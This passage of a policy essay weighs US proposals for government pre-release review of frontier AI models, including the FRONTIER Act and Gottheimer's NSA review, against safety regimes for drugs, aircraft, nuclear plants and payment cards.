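Only a gate would prevent a developer from skipping a test and releasing early. Under an emergency brake, a developer could still do this, and the government might not learn enough to act. The FRONTIER Act relies on audits and daily penalties to discourage it. Those penalties could become large over a long violation, but releasing a model one week early would cost the developer at most about $7 million for a single continuing violation.

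A power to block release also means that a bad evaluation result has a consequence, whereas the laws of California, New York and Illinois let each company's own framework determine what follows. This power matters most for open-weight models, because no later penalty can undo their release.

### Objections, and how well the bills answer them

The most obvious drawback is delay. A two-month wait is longer than Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run, and hospitals and banks would also have to wait for better defences. However, much of the government's review could overlap with the company's own testing, and the EU's code already treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A fixed deadline also lets companies plan, and it puts them at little competitive disadvantage if their rivals face it too. The law would therefore have to cover foreign models released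 in the United States, or it would give Chinese developers the advantage that opponents of regulation fear.

The government would sometimes hold back a safe model. Suppose it reviews 20 models a year, of which two are dangerous. If its tests flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, they would flag an average of 1.6 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones a year, so more than half of the flagged models would be safe.

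Blocking a flagged model can still make sense, even if it may be safe. If wrongly blocking a safe model costs D and releasing a dangerous one costs H, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above D / (D + H). With D at $100 million and H at $1 billion, that threshold is about 9%, and a flagged model in the example has a 47% chance of being dangerous. The government can also reduce the cost of a mistake by asking for a safeguard instead of a ban, as the NSA could under Gottheimer's bill, or by testing again before it makes an order permanent.

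It is less clear that the government has the people to do this well. If five companies each submitted four models a year, and each review occupied ten specialists for 60 days, the NSA would need about 33 full-time specialists. That is close to the 36 people in the European Commission's evaluation unit, so it is feasible for a large agency. Finding the right expertise would be harder, because the NSA would probably have to borrow biologists. Gottheimer argues that outside testers could not replace the NSA, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. They could still do part of the work, particularly in biology.

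The FRONTIER Act has a more serious version of this problem, as the title of the essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* suggests. The bill gives a new under secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules but doesn't authorise a budget for the work, and the fees it imposes on developers cover only the cost of registration. The June draft was better on this point. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it would have established CAISI in law and authorised $100 million a year, ten times the centre's budget, for three years. It would also have let the centre pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

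A review that delays revenue from a new model by sixty days might be fatal for a start-up that is running out of money, while for OpenAI it would be an inconvenience. The usual remedy is to exempt small developers. All these proposals do so except perhaps Gottheimer's, for which the Commerce Department would write the rules. But the FRONTIER Act's exemption is too broad, because the main duties apply only to developers that exceed both the revenue and the spending threshold. A laboratory that had spent $10 billion and sold nothing would not need an audit. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, on which its draft bill builds, covers a company that trains very large models and exceeds either threshold. The FRONTIER Act also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, although better algorithms will make smaller training runs more dangerous.

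The best-supported objection is political misuse. A president could threaten to delay a model because its developer had criticised him, or speed up approval of a friend's model. The administration already has ways to do this. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that in June the Commerce Department required export licences by letter for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards. The account has few sources, but it is consistent with the forced shutdown of Anthropic's newest models that month.

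A good statute would limit a power that officials already exercise without published rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, though with redactions, and notify Congress within three days. But an official could still cite a different ground, such as export control. A developer also couldn't ask a court to lift a provisional order, which could last 45 days, unless it challenged the law itself as unconstitutional. Anthropic's draft would protect companies better because a judge would have to agree first. Gottheimer's bill gives the NSA's recommendations great weight, so it particularly needs a clear limit on what the agency may recommend and a quick appeal.

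The First Amendment may restrict all of these schemes. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that it protects computer source code, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require government permission before publication. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights count as speech. If they do, a court might require safeguards like those in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case: a short, fixed period of review, a prompt decision by a judge, and the burden of proof on the government. Anthropic's draft comes closest to this, while Gottheimer's bill at least has a fixed period.

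Supporters can reply that a review of whether a model can break into a power station's computers concerns what the model does, not the opinions it expresses. This argument is strong for cyberattacks and weapons, but it would be much weaker if Congress added persuasion or misinformation to the list of dangers to be reviewed. Commenting on the White House's legislative framework in March, Schruers warned that an approach "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". A law requiring review will also be easier to defend if its list of dangers is narrow.

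### A Democratic Congress and a reluctant president

The November elections improved the prospects for some kind of federal law. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will have a majority of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

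A majority in Congress is not enough to pass a law over the president's objection. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans there. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him, assuming every member voted and all Democrats agreed.

Trump prefers self-policing, and his administration has opposed rules much weaker than compulsory review. In February, the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah bill by Fiefia, a member of Trump's party, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the state senate.

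The White House does, however, want Congress to replace state rules with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as its legislative framework of March requested. The president can't abolish state laws by executive order, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center has repeatedly argued, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A bargain may therefore be possible in which Democrats accept some preemption in return for audits and incident reporting.

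Trahan's rewrite makes the bargain harder to strike, because companies would get much less of the uniformity they want if stricter state laws survive. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not endorsed the changes. Her new version would also add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors. But she would have struggled to win over her own party with the old version. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI, which Gottheimer co-chairs, did not support the June draft.

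Democrats also disagree about who should be in charge and what to do first. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI, to protect their own committees' authority. Ted Lieu, another co-chair of the commission, is promoting a bill that would require companies to maintain a way to shut their systems down, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. But more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus that plans to help write and advance bills.

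A law on audits and incident reporting therefore looks possible in 2027 or 2028, perhaps with an emergency power limited in ways the companies like. A compulsory NSA review is less likely, since the president would have to sign a law that abandons the principle in his own executive order. Another serious incident could change that quickly. Lieu unveiled his bill just after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, from his office, describes how the incident led lawmakers to push for compulsory testing before release.

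## How other industries made safety testing routine

A disaster can end a long argument over safety law. Wildeford cites a dam in Austin, Pennsylvania, that collapsed in 1911, killed 78 people and led directly to the state's first dam safety law. American drug approval and the nuclear industry's peer review system also took their present form after disasters. Aircraft certification and payment card security owe more to companies that stood to lose customers or money.

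### Drugs: proof before sale

Before 1962, an American drug company had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not act within 60 days, the company could start selling it, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Gottheimer's bill would likewise let AI developers launch if the NSA missed its deadline of at most 60 days.

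Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drugs in 1959, mainly because he thought patients were paying too much. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, recounts that his original bill lacked support in the Senate. Then thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it because the safety evidence was mostly anecdotal. But companies could still give unapproved drugs to qualified investigators if they labelled the drugs experimental, and the manufacturer had sent thalidomide to 1,200 American doctors without the FDA's knowledge. It caused birth defects in 17 American babies. Requiring review of AI models only before public release would leave a similar gap, since a model can do harm while only its developer or early partners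 are using it.

Congress passed a revised bill unanimously in October 1962. Since then, companies have had to prove in well-controlled clinical studies that a drug works. The companies run these trials themselves, and the FDA reviews the evidence and inspects the factories. The agency has 180 days to evaluate an application. If it misses that deadline, the company can no longer start selling the drug and has to wait until the FDA approves it.

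The best evidence for the new rule comes from drugs that companies were already selling. The FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, with help from 180 specialists on 30 panels, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*. By 1984 the review had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 (about 30%) ineffective, with 167 undecided. Doctors had been prescribing the ineffective products for years. These figures don't show how many lives the law saved, or how many patients suffered while waiting for a good drug to be approved.

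Bringing a drug to market takes ten to twelve years, according to FDA commissioner Marty Makary in The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. Congress and the FDA have added faster routes. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that more than half of products used at least one expedited pathway or special designation. Since 1992, more than one approval in ten has relied on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients want. AI evaluators use proxy tasks in much the same way. Early approval on such evidence is safe only if the regulator acts on what it learns later, and the article on aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, expresses doubt that the FDA can be relied on to do so.

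### Aircraft: testing by the manufacturer

People would fly much less if they thought it dangerous, so the aviation industry had its own reasons to want safety rules. Airlines developed shared practices, and Congress introduced federal certification of aircraft in 1926. Today the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks each new design against its own requirements and standards from industry bodies before approving it. A design that fails can't carry passengers, and the FAA can ground an aircraft already in service.

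The FAA leaves much of the checking to employees of the manufacturer who act as its representatives. They know the aircraft better than an outsider would, and the FAA doesn't have to duplicate the company's engineering staff. But the manufacturer pays them and decides their promotions.

This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software acted on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and the FAA's specialists did not fully understand the change. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing had certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Managers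 often overruled technical experts to protect the schedule.

Commercial flying became very safe while manufacturers did much of the checking, so the 96% figure is weaker evidence against delegation than it seems. Delegation became dangerous when the FAA could no longer judge the work independently and the people doing it were afraid to report problems. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

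Frontier developers have even more control over their tests than Boeing had, since Boeing had to meet requirements that the FAA wrote. In the United States, an AI company usually sets its own capability threshold, then chooses, runs and scores the test. Late changes are a problem in AI too, as the dispute over OpenAI's o1 showed.

### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed American reactors, and their operators had liability insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that plant owners then realised they were "hostages of each other", because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against them all. The owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police themselves.

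The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants, collects best practices and gives each operator a report card with recommendations. It relies mostly on peer pressure, but a bad inspection can also cost an operator money. An operator has to belong to INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the industry owns jointly, and the inspections affect its premium. If that isn't enough, the regulator can revoke the plant's licence. INPO once got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by leaking damning information to the regulator.

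Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation. Camacho's article on INPO, quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists, adds that every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member and that the country hasn't had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. The accident record is weaker evidence than it seems. If each of 100 reactors had a 1 in 5,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the country would still have about a 45% chance of going 40 years without one. The government also tightened its own rules after 1979, so any improvement in safety can't be credited to INPO alone.

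A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide things. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out in the case. Trout reports that the two companies settled abruptly, under pressure from other plant owners who wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

INPO's membership is also less secure than it was. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join. Even if they don't join, they still need a government licence to run a reactor, whereas a new AI developer that refused to join a similar body could train a model without anyone's permission.

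### Card payments: a standard enforced by contract

Visa, Mastercard and other card companies once ran separate security programmes for the shops that accepted their cards. In 2004 they issued a joint one, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The newsletter Cartomancy Labs explains that they did this because the whole payment system shares the cost when criminals steal card data from a shop, but the shop alone pays to prevent the theft.

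The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to any business that stores, processes or transmits card data. Its rules include how to protect stored and transmitted data, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*. Card companies require compliance in their contracts with banks, which require it of shops. A shop that doesn't comply can face charges and, in the worst case, lose the ability to take cards. According to TrustAtlas' *PCI DSS*, the number of transactions determines whether a business completes a self-assessment questionnaire or needs an on-site assessment.

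It is doubtful how well contracts enforce the standard. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) argues that it is poorly enforced and that too few companies comply. The paper also cites an estimate that 63% of American cardholders, or about 134 million people, have been victims of fraud. That figure is weak evidence about the standard, because it includes people whose cards were physically stolen and doesn't show how much fraud there would have been otherwise. But enforcement by contract has an obvious weakness, because card companies and banks earn money from every sale and so lose income if they cut off a large retailer.

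A comment on the forum post *Seeking paid case studies on standards* suggests PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, as a precedent for AI because it addresses adversaries whose methods aren't fully known. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) argue more broadly for private standards. They regard voluntary standards, developed through an open process, as the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI when ideal governance is out of reach, and cite the success of standards for earlier digital technologies. However, many digital standards need little outside enforcement because products that don't comply won't work properly. For example, a phone that doesn't follow the Wi-Fi standard can't connect. An AI model works just as well if its developer skips a biology test, so someone has to check that the test was done.

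### How frontier AI differs

| | Does the product stay as tested? | How can problems come to light before serious harm? | Who can refuse an untested product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Yes | Controlled trials | The FDA |
| Aircraft | Mostly; significant design changes need approval | Simulations, flight tests and near misses | The FAA |
| Nuclear plants | Mostly; a plant runs for decades | Inspections and near misses | The regulator and, for cover against damage, the industry's insurer |
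| Card systems | No; shops keep changing their software | Simulated attacks and inspections | Banks and card companies |
| Frontier AI | No; developers retrain models and users give them new tools | Capability evaluations, which can miss an ability | The European Commission, within the EU; elsewhere mostly individual customers |

The pace of AI releases makes drug approval the hardest of the four to copy. A company that updated its model every 11 weeks, as OpenAI did with Astra, would have two newer versions ready before the FDA's 180 days were over. Aircraft certification is better suited to updates, because the manufacturer can seek approval for a change without certifying the whole aircraft again. But somebody has to judge how much the change matters, and that judgment went badly wrong with the 737 MAX. INPO and the card companies avoid part of this problem by checking how a business operates,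 which changes more slowly than its software.

A drug company can't sell a drug without demonstrating a benefit, so it has a strong reason to run a large trial. An AI developer can usually release its model if a test for danger is inconclusive, so a small trial may suit it. If developers had to rule out a doubling of novices' success rate, the 2025 wet-lab trial would have counted as a failure because its result was too imprecise.

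Such a rule would be expensive. If about 6% of participants in each group succeeded, the trial would have needed roughly 250 people per group to rule out a doubling of the success rate, more than three times as many as it had. The result would still apply only to the models participants used.

Some researchers are optimistic about borrowing from older industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals that would make AI developers demonstrate that they keep certain risks below a set level, as nuclear operators must. Nuclear engineers can use decades of records to estimate how often a pump or valve will fail. Nobody has comparable records for a new AI model, so its developer would have to rely much more on judgement. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for approval regulation of frontier AI but accepts that regulators have groundwork to do first.

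The small number of frontier developers makes an AI version of INPO more plausible, since a few companies can watch each other closely. It also limits the risk of what Trout calls the unilateralist's curse, in which one developer releases a dangerous model because it mistakenly believes the model is safe. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is about 23% with five developers and 64% with twenty. Trout sees a possible start in the Frontier Model Forum but thinks it has a very long way to go. Compulsory membership would stop newcomers from staying out. However, RAND, which studied American security compliance regimes for lessons about AI, warns that overly strict security requirements could create barriers for small firms.

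### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that AI models should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). But the executive order Trump signed the next month is voluntary and requires no proof of safety.

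Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, objected to the comparison with the FDA when the order was still a draft. Congress created the FDA as a civilian agency that answers to the public, while the draft gave the testing to the NSA, whose work is secret by default. Görgen argues that a model the NSA has examined in secret hasn't passed a safety review, because the agency knows what the model can do and the public doesn't. The objection applies equally to the final order, which kept the NSA in charge.

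An opponent of drug-style approval reaches a similar conclusion. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects any AI approval agency to be vulnerable to industry influence and political favouritism, and thinks formal approval would be too heavy-handed for a fast-moving technology. But he considers the current informal vetting worse, because a formal system at least has to give technical reasons and allow appeals. He cites the delayed release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request, and the shutdown of Anthropic's models. He complains that nobody knows what made these models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

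Drug companies run their own clinical trials under FDA rules, and the FDA then reviews the evidence independently. Hatheway (2026), arguing for independent testing in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, is therefore only half right to cite these trials as proof that other high-stakes industries don't let companies evaluate their own risks. The FDA's review depends on having enough experts to find faults in the evidence. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States go straight into industry, so an AI regulator would struggle to hire them.

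### Could an insurer or a customer insist on tests?

Trout proposes making the leading developers buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a specialised insurer that they own together. Under his proposal, a developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned, because it would still carry the risk itself. The joint insurer could inspect its members, fund safety research and charge members more if their testing was careless. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in the idea, but he expects no such insurer to emerge without government intervention and notes that existing AI policies cover only small and medium-sized accidents.

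Insurers push harder for better tests when they would have to pay more for an accident. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, and better testing would halve that chance. The tests would prevent an average of $50 million in damage a year. But if the policy paid out at most $1 billion, they would save the insurer an average of only $1 million a year, and it would have little reason to offer a discount larger than that. The operators of Three Mile Island had liability insurance, and it did not prevent the accident. Insurance can even make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for part of the damage.

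Large customers, such as cloud providers and government departments, could require testing in their contracts without waiting for a law, much as card companies do. But card companies wrote their standard to reduce their own losses, whereas most victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would have no contract with the developer or its customers. Some of the largest cloud providers also develop frontier models, which gives them a reason to keep the requirements easy to meet. A government buyer doesn't have that conflict, but its requirement would matter only to developers that wanted its business.
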